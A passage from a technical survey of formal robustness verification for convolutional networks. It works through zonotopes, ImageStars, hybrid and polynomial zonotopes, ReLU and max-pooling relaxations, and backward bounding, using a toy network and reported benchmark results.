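The bias should be added only to the centre, and a program that also adds it to the generators can produce false proofs. Suppose the toy filter has a bias of 0.1 and only $x_3$ varies. The output $y_1$ then ranges from 0 to 0.2. The generator of $x_3$ contributes −0.1 to $y_1$, so wrongly adding the bias to it would cancel this contribution, and the program would compute that $y_1$ is always 0.1.

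With the correct rule, the toy network's six generators change as follows.

| Pixel | Generator before | Generator after |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0, 0) |
| $x_3$ | (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) |
| $x_4$ | (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0, −0.1, 0, 0.1) |
| $x_5$ | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.1, 0) |
| $x_6$ | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 0, −0.1) |

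Apart from the factor 0.1, the right-hand column lists the columns of the unrolled matrix, because each column of that matrix is the layer's response to a single pixel. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image varies independently, the set needs 3,072 generators. After the layer with 32 filters, each generator holds 32,768 numbers, so together they hold as many numbers as the full unrolled matrix has entries. Working on images therefore saves memory only if the set has few generators or the program skips the zeros.

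Some useful sets have few generators. A brightness change that affects all pixels equally needs only one, whatever the image size. In the toy network, the edge filter turns this generator into (0, 0, 0, 0), whereas intervals still give every output a radius of 0.2, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

### What overlapping windows share

Pixel $x_3$ enters $y_1 = x_1 - x_3$ with a minus sign and $y_3 = x_3 - x_5$ with a plus sign. In their sum it cancels:

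$$y_1 + y_3 = x_1 - x_5 \in [0.4,\ 0.8].$$

The generators give this result directly, because the entries −0.1 and 0.1 in the row for $x_3$ add up to zero. Interval arithmetic on the separate ranges [−0.2, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.8] gives [0.2, 1.0], which is twice as wide.

The pairs $(y_1, y_3)$ that permitted images can produce form a hexagon, which is the rectangle defined by the two outputs' ranges with two corners cut off. The hexagon covers 75% of the rectangle's area. The pairs $(y_2, y_4)$ depend on the other three pixels and form a hexagon of the same shape, so the true set fills 56% of the four-dimensional box.

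A later layer may well compute such a sum. For example, a filter with kernel (1, 0, 1) would do so if applied after the edge filter, and the two filters together equal a single filter with kernel (1, 0, 0, 0, −1). The absolute values of that kernel's weights add up to 2, but interval propagation multiplies the sums for the two separate kernels, which gives 4.

Intervals lose precision when the contributions of a shared pixel would partly cancel. In $y_3 - y_1 = 2x_3 - x_1 - x_5$, the contributions of $x_3$ reinforce each other instead, so intervals give the exact range, [0.2, 1.0].

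In image networks the overlap is much larger. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of one, a pixel away from the edge contributes to nine outputs in each channel, and two adjacent outputs share six of their nine pixels. A stride of three removes the overlap within a channel, but outputs of different channels at the same position still depend on the same nine pixels.

Overlap also determines whether the toy network's property, that $z_1$ stays below $z_2$, can be proved. The first ReLU clips the range of $y_1$ to [0, 0.2] and leaves those of $y_2$ and $y_3$ at [0.4, 0.8]. The second convolution adds neighbours, so interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 1.0] for $z_1 = r_1 + r_2$ and [0.8, 1.6] for $z_2 = r_2 + r_3$. These ranges overlap, so the interval proof fails.

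Each $r_i$ now gets its own generator. The one for $r_2$ is (0, 0.2, 0, 0), and the kernel (1, 1) turns it into (0.2, 0.2, 0), which raises or lowers $z_1$ and $z_2$ together. It cancels in the difference $z_2 - z_1 = r_3 - r_1$, which therefore lies in [0.2, 0.8]. The middle score is always the largest, so the property holds. The proof works even though the new generators do not capture that $r_1$ and $r_3$ both depend on $x_3$.

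### How far one pixel spreads

A generator for a single pixel starts with one nonzero entry and spreads with every layer. If its nonzero region is $w$ positions wide, a layer with kernel length $k$ and stride $s$ widens it to at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{w + k - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions, rounding up, unless it reaches the edge of the image first. In the toy network, the generator of $x_3$ extends from $y_1$ to $y_3$ after one layer. Leaving out the ReLU, the second convolution turns (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) into (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so a change in this one pixel reaches every output.

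With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of one, the region grows to 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 positions over the first three layers. Pooling shrinks both the region and the image. VGG16, a well-known image classifier, has 13 such convolution layers in five blocks, each followed by a pooling layer that halves the height and width. By the end of the third block, one pixel can influence 10 × 10 of the 56 × 56 positions, and in the last convolution layer 13 × 13 of the 14 × 14. That last layer has 512 channels, so the generator of a single pixel may contain 86,528 nonzero numbers out of 100,352. Skipping zeros therefore saves a lot in the early layers but very little in the late ones.

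### ImageStars

In a zonotope each factor varies between −1 and 1 regardless of the others. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, dropped this restriction. An ImageStar consists of an anchor image $c$, generator images $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a system of linear inequalities for the factors:

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

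The matrix $C$ has one row for each inequality. If the only inequalities are $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$, the ImageStar is a zonotope. Further inequalities can cut off parts of this set. For example, $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_6 \le 1$ would limit how much the toy image can brighten overall without limiting how much it can darken. A zonotope cannot represent this asymmetry because it is always symmetric about its centre.

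A convolution layer convolves the anchor and the generator images, adds the bias only to the anchor, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The proof is the same as for zonotopes, because it doesn't depend on the limits on the factors. Average pooling is applied to the anchor and each generator separately. A fully connected layer first flattens the anchor and generators into vectors, and batch normalisation rescales them all but shifts only the anchor. All these layers map the set exactly, without using the solver.

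The extra freedom of an ImageStar means that finding the range of a single pixel takes more computation. For a zonotope, the verifier adds up absolute values. For an ImageStar, it solves two linear programs, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. Tran and colleagues estimate that at 0.01 seconds per program, a set of 224 × 224 images with 32 channels would take about ten hours. Their tool therefore first computes rough ranges from the limits of the individual factors, and solves linear programs only where these ranges are inconclusive.

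Such doubts arise at ReLUs and max pooling. The exact scheme splits the set wherever a ReLU's input can have either sign. One part receives the inequality that the input is at least 0 and keeps the pixel as it is. The other part receives the opposite inequality, and the pixel becomes 0 in the anchor and in every generator. (At max pooling, the scheme splits the set according to which pixel is the largest.)

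In the toy network $y_1 = 0.1\alpha_1 - 0.1\alpha_3$, so the split is between $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_3$ and $\alpha_1 \le \alpha_3$. A similar split for $y_4$ gives four ImageStars, and the second convolution then processes each of them. $z_2$ exceeds $z_1$ by at least 0.2 where $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_3$ and by at least 0.4 elsewhere, and both bounds are exact. In general, $N$ unstable ReLUs can produce $2^N$ sets. The program can process these sets in parallel and trace any unsafe outputs back to the images that cause them.

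The approximate scheme keeps one ImageStar instead of splitting it. For each uncertain pixel, it adds a new factor and a few inequalities, so it is sound but may return "unknown".

Tran and colleagues measured how much time each type of layer took on VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16. The 18 ReLU layers and five max pooling layers took most of the time because the linear programs arise in those layers. The convolution and fully connected layers took very little.

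### The VGG experiments and their input sets

VGG16 and VGG19 have more than 100 million parameters each, and in 2020 few verification methods could handle networks of this kind. Tran and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers and ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that makes the network choose another class. From each original image $x^0$ and its attacked version $x^{\text{adv}}$ they formed the input set

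$$\{\, x^0 + (l + t)\,(x^{\text{adv}} - x^0) \;:\; 0 \le t \le \delta \,\}$$

with $l$ equal to 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98 and $\delta$ equal to $10^{-7}$ or $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This is a short line segment, most of the way from the original to the attacked image. It has one generator image and one factor. Tran and colleagues do not report how many pixels the attack changed, but however many there were, they all moved together.

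The segment is extremely short. If the attack changed a pixel by 10 of the 255 brightness steps, that pixel varies by only a millionth of a step within the smaller set. Single-precision numbers near 100 are almost eight millionths apart, so a network running in that format would usually receive the same pixel value throughout the set.

On VGG16, the approximate scheme verified 17 of the 20 sets in all six settings. On VGG19, it verified all 20 for $l$ = 0.96 and 0.97, and 19 for 0.98. The reported times were between 314 and 340 seconds per setting. A polytope method modelled on DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron from above and below with linear functions, verified the same number of sets in every setting. It took about as long as the approximate scheme in most settings, but in one it took 469 seconds compared with the scheme's 333, and in another 885 compared with 339.

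For a single bell pepper image, Tran and colleagues also compared the two ImageStar schemes, at attack levels from 50% to almost 99%:

| Network | Exact scheme, seconds | Approximate scheme, seconds | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 64 to 68 | 59 to 61 | Both proved robustness at every level |
| VGG19 | 67 to 1,770 | 63 to 201 | Both proved it up to 97%; from 98% on, the exact scheme found violations and the approximate one returned "unknown" |

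In one of the violations, VGG19 misclassified the pepper as a strawberry. On VGG16, the exact scheme is hardly slower than the approximate one, which suggests that very few ReLUs change sign along such a short segment. Tran and colleagues conclude that the methods of the time, including their own, could handle large networks only with small input sets. For example, they calculate that 100 splits in VGG19's first ReLU layer would produce an ImageStar of about 2.4 GB in the approximate scheme.

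### Comparison with zonotope and polytope tools

The differences between methods show up better on smaller networks, where the input sets were much larger. Tran and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on MNIST and, in 100 images, let every pixel of at least a threshold brightness drop to almost black. At a threshold of 250 out of 255, this affected 15 pixels per image on average, each independently of the others. When an affected pixel could take any value from 0 to 1% of its original brightness, the results were:

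| Network | Proved, polytope | Proved, ImageStar | Seconds, polytope | Seconds, ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84 | 87 | 18 | 28 |
| Medium | 73 | 99 | 627 | 257 |
| Large | 83 | 99 | 5,221 | 232 |

With larger sets, the polytope method ran out of memory on the large network. The zonotope method did not verify any image on any network. In one example it took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 for the approximate ImageStar and 0.3 for the polytope method.

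Tran and colleagues programmed both rival methods in these tests themselves, inside their own tool. In an appendix, they compare ImageStars with the original implementation of the zonotope method, ERAN-DeepZ, on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolution layers and two max pooling layers, and the gap almost disappears. In the hardest setting, ImageStars verified 46 of 48 images in 468 seconds, and DeepZ verified 44 in 129 seconds. The two tests use different networks and perturbations, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But the zonotope method's complete failure on MNIST is probably due more to the reimplementation than to zonotopes themselves.

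Zonotopes are exact in the linear layers but can still lose a lot of precision elsewhere. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared them with star sets, the vector version of ImageStars, on 45 small fully connected networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For one property, the zonotope method produced 2 proofs in 3 seconds, and the approximate star method produced 29 in 52 seconds. These networks have no convolutions, so the difference comes from the ReLUs.

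### NNV today

Tran and colleagues implemented ImageStars in NNV, a MATLAB tool now in its third version. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, in which ImageStars are one case of a general template whose anchor and generators can be vectors, images or whole videos. The definition for images is unchanged.

Its recent results on convolutional networks are mixed. Tumlin and colleagues ran the approximate scheme on 30 problems from OVAL21, a convolutional benchmark set. It proved none, found counterexamples for 10, left 14 undecided and timed out on 6. On 62 problems about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, it proved 10 and refuted 47, in 0.29 seconds on average. On an MNIST network with shortcut connections between layers, a faster and looser variant proved all 25 test images, even at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The reported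 time rose from 6 seconds at a radius of 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255.

For networks too large for sound analysis, NNV now offers a probabilistic mode that learns an output set from sampled inputs. With 99.9% confidence, the set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. Because the set may omit some outputs, it is not an outer-approximation, and verdicts based on it are not proofs in the sense used here. Tumlin and colleagues used this mode to check three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, in under 135 seconds each.

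NNV still competes with other verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came fifth of 13 tools. NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact scheme where possible. Another entrant, nnenum, also uses ImageStars for convolutions and other linear layers, and its developers have reduced the memory that convolutions need. Expectations have changed a lot since the bell pepper example. Problems in the competition's VGG16 benchmark range from a change to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values.

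### Hybrid and polynomial zonotopes

The exact ImageStar scheme ends up with a long list of sets, and every later convolution has to process each of them. A hybrid zonotope packs such a list into one object. It has ordinary generators $g_i$, whose factors vary between −1 and 1, and binary generators $h_j$, whose factors can only be −1 or 1. Linear equations tie the factors together:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i + \sum_j \eta_j h_j \;:\; \xi_i \in [-1, 1],\ \eta_j \in \{-1, 1\},\ A\xi + B\eta = d \,\Big\}.$$

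If $x_3$ in the toy image can only be 0.7 or 0.9 and the other pixels are fixed, a single binary generator (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) describes the set. The edge filter turns it into (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), so the pair $(y_1, y_3)$ is either (0.1, 0.5) or (−0.1, 0.7). An ordinary zonotope would have to include the whole segment between these two points. With $n$ binary factors, a hybrid zonotope can describe up to $2^n$ separate pieces, which lets it represent a ReLU exactly without splitting the set.

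A convolution takes no more computation per generator on a hybrid zonotope than on an ordinary one. It applies the filter once to the centre and once to each generator, continuous or binary, and leaves the equations unchanged. Zhang and Xu unroll the layer into a matrix first, though the definition doesn't require this. Computing the range of a pixel is harder because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which searches over the binary factors as well as the continuous ones. The description of the set also grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Zhang and Xu's earlier method solved such programs at every layer, and they switched to the looser ranges from CROWN to handle larger networks.

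Polynomial zonotopes keep the factors continuous but allow products and powers of them:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_i \Big( \prod_k \alpha_k^{e_{ki}} \Big) g_i \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_k \le 1 \,\Big\},$$

where the exponents $e_{ki}$ are whole numbers from 0 upwards. Such a set can be curved. In a two-pixel image, the generator (1, 0) with factor $\alpha$ and the generator (0, 1) with factor $\alpha^2$ trace a piece of a parabola. A convolution again acts only on the centre and the generators, and the exponents stay the same.

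If a filter subtracts the second pixel of this image from the first, the output is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which lies between −2 and 0.25. Ignoring that both terms contain the same $\alpha$ means subtracting the interval [0, 1] from [−1, 1], which gives a looser upper bound of 1. But finding the exact bound of 0.25 requires maximising a polynomial, which is easy with one factor and NP-hard in general. Tools usually compute a looser bound more quickly, for example by treating each product as an independent factor, which turns the set back into a zonotope. The number of terms can also grow quickly if later steps multiply factors together.

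With known weights, a convolution never creates new products, so polynomial zonotopes gain nothing from it. Uncertain weights change this. Take a weight of $1 + 0.1\kappa$ and a pixel of $0.8 + 0.1\alpha$, with both factors between −1 and 1. Their product is

$$0.8 + 0.1\alpha + 0.08\kappa + 0.01\,\alpha\kappa .$$

A polynomial zonotope represents the last term exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope needs the error term mentioned earlier. NNV handles uncertain weights with its own method, ModelStar, which works for fully connected and two-dimensional convolution layers. According to Tumlin and colleagues, ModelStar computes the uncertain layer's exact output set when only that layer's weights vary and the input is a single image. When several layers are uncertain, it computes a sound outer-approximation instead.

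## ReLU and max pooling between convolutions

Convolutions transform zonotopes exactly, so a zonotope method can lose precision only at the nonlinear layers between convolutions. Without the ReLU, the difference between the toy network's first two scores would be $z_1 - z_2 = y_1 - y_3 = x_1 - 2x_3 + x_5$, and the generators would give its exact range, [−1.0, −0.2]. With the ReLU, the exact range is [−0.8, −0.2], and the zonotope result depends on how the verifier encloses the bend in the ReLU's graph.

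### Enclosing an unstable ReLU

Only an unstable ReLU, whose input $x$ lies in a range $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, needs an approximation. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, which introduced the DeepZ verifier in 2018, place the graph between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda$:

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \lambda x + g .$$

The lower line is valid for every slope between 0 and 1. The upper line has to clear both ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, so the gap $g$ must be at least $-\lambda l$ and at least $(1-\lambda)u$. The first of these grows with $\lambda$ and the second shrinks, so the smallest gap occurs where they are equal:

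$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad g = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

The verifier then takes the line halfway between the two and lets a new factor $\nu$ cover the distance to either side:

$$r = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}, \qquad -1 \le \nu \le 1 .$$

In the zonotope, this multiplies the neuron's entry in the centre and in every existing generator by $\lambda$, adds $\mu$ to the centre, and adds one new generator whose only nonzero entry is $\mu$, at this neuron. The result is sound because for every input in the range some value of $\nu$ gives the true output. DeepZ also rounds its coefficients outwards to cover floating-point errors, with the limits discussed earlier.

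The parallelogram between the lines has area $-ul$. The smallest convex set containing the graph is the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, which has half that area. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent the triangle.

### The toy property, through the ReLU

For $r_1$ the range of the input is [−0.2, 0.2], so $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.05$. Writing $\alpha_i$ for the factor of pixel $i$, we get

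$$r_1 = 0.05 + 0.05\alpha_1 - 0.05\alpha_3 + 0.05\nu, \qquad r_3 = 0.6 + 0.1\alpha_3 - 0.1\alpha_5 .$$

As before, $r_2$ cancels in the difference of the scores:

$$z_1 - z_2 = r_1 - r_3 = -0.55 + 0.05\alpha_1 - 0.15\alpha_3 + 0.1\alpha_5 + 0.05\nu .$$

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.35, so the difference lies in [−0.9, −0.2] and is always negative, which proves the property. The exact lower bound is −0.8. The computed bound is 0.1 too low because the relaxation allows $r_1$ to fall to −0.1, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

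The previous proof, which gave $r_1$ a generator of its own with the range [0, 0.2], found the exact range. It used the same kind of relaxation with a slope of 0, where $r_1 = 0.1 + 0.1\nu$ no longer depends on the pixels at all. In the plane of input and output, that relaxation has twice the area of DeepZ's, yet here it gives the better answer. For the sum $r_1 + r_3$, which a later filter with kernel (1, 0, 1) would compute, the order is reversed:

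| Treatment of $r_1$ | Range of $r_1 - r_3$ | Range of $r_1 + r_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 | [−0.8, −0.2] | [0.4, 1.0] |
| Slope 0.5, as in DeepZ | [−0.9, −0.2] | [0.4, 0.9] |
| Triangle | [−0.8, −0.2] | [0.4, 0.9] |
| Exact | [−0.8, −0.2] | [0.4, 0.8] |

Minimising the area of the ReLU relaxation is a sensible default, but it does not guarantee the tightest bound on the quantity that decides whether the proof succeeds. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as either parallelogram, but computing its bounds requires linear programming instead of a sum of absolute values.

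Zhang and Xu use the triangle only for unstable ReLUs with lopsided input ranges, where $|l|/u$ or $u/|l|$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Their hybrid zonotopes represent every other unstable ReLU exactly, which adds a binary factor for each. By the gap formula, the ranges [−0.2, 0.2] and [−0.01, 0.39] have gaps of 0.1 and about 0.01, even though their widths are equal, so the triangle loses little precision when the range is lopsided.

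### Why convolutions add so many generators

Each unstable ReLU adds a generator, and convolution layers have many ReLUs relative to their number of parameters. The layer with 32 filters from earlier has 896 parameters and 32,768 neurons, or about 37 neurons per parameter. In a fully connected layer, the neurons cannot outnumber the parameters because each neuron has its own weights. A fully connected layer with 100 neurons on the same image has 307,300 parameters but adds at most 100 generators.

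In the worst case, the convolution layer's ReLUs add 32,768 generators to the 3,072 from the pixels. Together they take up 4.7 GB if every entry is stored at four bytes. Storing only the nonzero entries helps at first, but a second layer with 32 filters of size 3 × 3 turns each ReLU generator's single nonzero entry into as many as 288, and its own ReLUs add more generators.

The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the perturbation radius. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to resist adversarial attacks. DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the tested images at a radius of 0.1, taking 5 seconds on average, and for 37% at a radius of 0.3, taking 17 seconds. They attribute the longer running times to the additional generators. The drop in proofs is harder to interpret, because some of the images may really have an adversarial neighbour at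 the larger radius.

### When several inputs compete

Max pooling replaces each window of values with the largest one. A ReLU compares one varying input with the constant 0, whereas a 2 × 2 pooling window compares four varying inputs. If the same input is the largest across the whole input set, the window outputs that input, and propagating the set through that window is exact.

Individual ranges may not be enough to show this. In the toy network, the interval ranges of $z_1$ and $z_2$ overlap, so a verifier that uses only those ranges can't tell which of the two a pooling window over them outputs, even though the proof above shows that it always outputs $z_2$.

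Tran and colleagues illustrate the undecided case with a window of four pixels: $4 + \alpha$, 3, 2 and 0, where $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2. The last two can never be the largest. The exact ImageStar scheme splits the set at $\alpha = -1$, with the first pixel as the output where $\alpha \ge -1$ and the second where $\alpha \le -1$. With four candidates in every window, pooling the 32 channels of a 32 × 32 layer could produce $4^{8192}$ sets. (The ReLUs of the same layer could produce $2^{32768}$, the square of that number, so the difficulty of max pooling does not come from the number of cases.)

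The approximate scheme adds one new factor $\beta$ for each undecided window. In the example it satisfies

$$\beta \ge 4 + \alpha, \qquad \beta \ge 3, \qquad \beta \le 6 .$$

The lower bounds are as tight as possible, but the upper bound is loose because it is constant. At $\alpha = -2$, it allows $\beta$ to be as large as 6, although the true maximum is 3. The line $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$ equals the true maximum at both ends of the range and stays above it in between. Replacing the constant with this line reduces the area of permitted values from 7.5 to 1.5.

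A verifier that handles only ReLUs can find the same line through the identity

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

Here the maximum equals $3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + \alpha)$, and the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 3]. The DeepZ relaxation has slope ¾ and $\mu = 0.375$, so its upper edge is $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$. Its lower edge is $3.75 + 0.75\alpha$, which drops to 2.25 where the true maximum is 3. A window with four candidates takes three such steps and can add three generators, while the ImageStar scheme adds one new factor.

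Hybrid zonotopes can represent max pooling exactly without splitting the set. Zhang and Xu write pooling over each window as a matrix that selects the window's pixels, followed by a "maxout" function that returns the largest. This function is piecewise linear, so binary factors can select which piece applies. Choosing among four pixels requires at least two binary factors, which makes later range computations harder. Their propagation algorithm handles only ReLU activations, but the identity above can turn a pooling layer into linear steps and ReLUs.

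### Linear bounds on the maximum

Many verifiers use only linear inequalities, without splitting or binary factors. The triangle relaxation is the obvious choice for ReLUs, but Ostrovsky and colleagues observed in 2022 that max pooling had no agreed standard. They proposed a set of upper bounds for it as part of CNN-Abs, their method for verifying convolutional networks by removing connections.

Let $b$ be the largest of the inputs $a_1, \dots, a_k$, with $a_i$ in $[l_i, u_i]$. Let $a_f$ be the input with the largest upper bound, $u_f$, and let $u_s$ be the second-largest upper bound. Finally, let $l_{\max}$ be the largest lower bound and $u_{\min}$ the smallest upper bound that is at least $l_{\max}$. If $u_s < l_{\max}$, then $a_f$ always wins and $b = a_f$. Otherwise, $b$ is at least as large as every $a_i$, and

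$$\begin{aligned} b &\le \lambda + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i - \lambda)}{u_i - l_i}\,(a_i - l_i) \quad \text{for } \lambda = l_{\max} \text{ and } \lambda = u_{\min}, \\ b &\le u_s + \frac{u_f - u_s}{u_f - l_f}\,(a_f - l_f). \end{aligned}$$

The last bound, slightly rearranged here, is a line that rises from $u_s$ to $u_f$ as $a_f$ moves from its lowest to its highest value. It is sound because it never falls below $a_f$ or $u_s$, and no input other than $a_f$ can exceed $u_s$. On the example by Tran and colleagues, it again gives $4.5 + 0.75\alpha$.

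For the bounds with $\lambda$, suppose that $a_m$ is the largest input. No term of the sum is negative, so dropping all but the term for $a_m$ can only lower the right-hand side. This leaves a line in $a_m$ that rises from $\lambda$ to $u_m$ and never falls below $a_m$, because $\lambda$ is at least $l_m$.

Three earlier relaxations used weaker upper bounds. The verifier Planet used $b \le l_{\max} + \sum_i (a_i - l_i)$, DeepPoly used the constant $u_f$, and CNN-Cert, a verifier built for convolutional networks, used a single $\lambda$ between $l_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$. Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that their own bounds together are at least as tight as all three combined. This holds for CNN-Cert because its bound changes linearly with $\lambda$, so for any given inputs one of the two endpoints gives a bound that is at least as tight.

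Their worked example has a convolution with three outputs, $c_0$ in [−2, 2], $c_1$ in [−3, 3] and $c_2$ in [−4, 4]. Max pooling computes $m_0 = \max(c_0, c_1)$ and $m_1 = \max(c_1, c_2)$, and the network outputs $y = m_0 + m_1$. Interval arithmetic gives $y \le 7$, and a linear program with the three earlier relaxations gives 7 as well. The new line bounds are

$$m_0 \le 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{6}c_1, \qquad m_1 \le 3.5 + \tfrac{1}{8}c_2 .$$

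With the new bounds, the linear program gives $y \le 6.5$. These numbers fit a convolution with kernel (1, −1) on pixels $x_0, x_1$ in [−1, 1] and $x_2, x_3$ in [−2, 2], for which the true maximum is 6. In that case, the new bounds would close half of the gap between the earlier bound and the true maximum. The CNN-Abs experiments do not measure how much the pooling bounds contribute on their own.

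### Newer bounds and what they gain

CNN-Abs can give all its inequalities to a linear program, but many faster tools must choose one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per neuron. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, proposed a verifier, Ti-Lin, that chooses the bounds enclosing the smallest volume around the maximum. A linear function's average over a box is its value at the centre, so minimising the volume means making the upper bound as low as possible at the centre. The paper reports radii up to 43.14% larger than DeepPoly's. The best reported gain over CNN-Cert is 253.54% in the abstract and 235.54% in the introduction.

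This criterion does not always determine a unique bound. The maximum is $u_f$ when $a_f$ is at its highest value and all other inputs are at their lowest, and it is $u_s$ at the opposite corner of the box. Any linear upper bound must therefore be at least $(u_f + u_s)/2$ at the centre. The line from $u_s$ to $u_f$ has exactly that value there, and with two inputs, so does the bound with $\lambda = l_{\max}$.

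Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) use that line in their verifier MaxLin, presented in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. They argue that a bound should be judged together with the activation layer that usually comes before max pooling. For a ReLU followed by max pooling, they prove that the line minimises the volume when the ReLU's upper bound has slope $u/(u-l)$.

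They compared MaxLin with CNN-Cert and Ti-Lin in the same framework, changing only the pooling bounds. The table gives the average radius that each could certify on ten images, when every pixel may change independently:

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

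MaxLin's largest gains are in the MNIST row, at 110.60% over CNN-Cert and 49.26% over Ti-Lin. Its gain over Ti-Lin is about 16% on the CIFAR-10 network and 4% on the Tiny ImageNet network, which has about 700,000 neurons and on which each method took about three hours per image. MaxLin's CIFAR-10 radius is still less than half a brightness step on the 255-step scale.

In a second framework, MaxLin certified radii up to 62.17% larger than DeepPoly's. Against 3DCertify, which searches through many candidate upper bounds, it was up to 39.94% better and up to 5.13 times as fast, but 1.43% worse on one network with sigmoid activations. Each network was tested on only ten images, so differences as small as 1.43% mean little. The large gains over CNN-Cert and DeepPoly are more convincing because they appear on nearly every network.

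The benefit of better pooling bounds depends on the benchmark. Max pooling still appears in the VGG16 problems of the 2026 verification competition and in the Conv_Maxpool networks from the benchmark collection of the verifier ERAN. On the MNIST version of Conv_Maxpool, MaxLin certified a radius of 0.0045, compared with 0.0032 for 3DCertify, but on the CIFAR-10 version the gain was only 4%. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Xu verify has no max pooling, so all of the approximation error comes from the ReLUs and from removing neurons.

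## Bounding backwards through local receptive fields

Zonotopes and ImageStars start at the input and collect generators at unstable ReLUs, including those that turn out not to matter for the property. CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards from the property. They write it as a linear expression in the last layer's values, replace each value with an expression in the previous layer's values, and repeat until only input pixels remain. In a convolutional network, many of these expressions stay short because each neuron depends on only a small part of the previous layer.

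### From the output back to the pixels

The toy property needs an upper bound on $z_1 - z_2 = r_1 - r_3$. The line through the two ends of the first ReLU's graph gives $r_1 \le 0.5y_1 + 0.1$, and $r_3$ equals $y_3$. Therefore

$$z_1 - z_2 \;\le\; 0.5y_1 - y_3 + 0.1 \;=\; 0.5x_1 - 1.5x_3 + x_5 + 0.1 .$$

For the unperturbed image, the right-hand side is −0.5. The calculation uses only half of the pixels, and each of these can add at most 0.1 times the absolute value of its coefficient, for a total of 0.3. The upper bound is therefore −0.2, which is exact and proves the property.

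In general, an upper bound has the form $\sum_i a_i r_i + c$. Where $a_i$ is positive, the verifier replaces $r_i$ with a line above the ReLU's graph, and where $a_i$ is negative, with a line below it. For an unstable ReLU with input $x$ in $[l, u]$, these lines are

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(x - l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

These lines need not be parallel, unlike DeepZ's, and the verifier can choose a different $\lambda$ for each bound it computes. With $\lambda = 0$, the lower bound on $z_1 - z_2$ is −0.8, which is exact, whereas DeepZ gives −0.9. The bounds on $r_1 + r_3$ are [0.4, 0.9]. Both results match the triangle relaxation's but don't require solving a linear program.

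auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the settings page of a library for such bounds, gives as the default a lower slope of 1 "when the slope of the upper bound is greater than one", and 0 otherwise. Read literally, this always selects 0, because $u/(u-l)$ is less than 1 for an unstable ReLU. A threshold of ½ makes more sense, because the slope 1 encloses the smaller area exactly when $u$ exceeds $|l|$. A poor choice only loosens the bound. The library can also search for the best slopes numerically, a method called α-CROWN, and every intermediate result is still sound.

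The verifier can also stop at any layer and insert the known ranges of that layer's variables. For $r_1 + r_3$, inserting the ranges of $r$ gives an upper bound of 1.0, and so does inserting those of $y$. Substituting back to the pixels gives $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_3 - x_5 + 0.1$, which has a tighter upper bound of 0.9 because part of $x_3$ cancels in the last substitution. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) explains that DeepPoly computes a bound at every step and keeps the tightest.

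### A convolution in reverse

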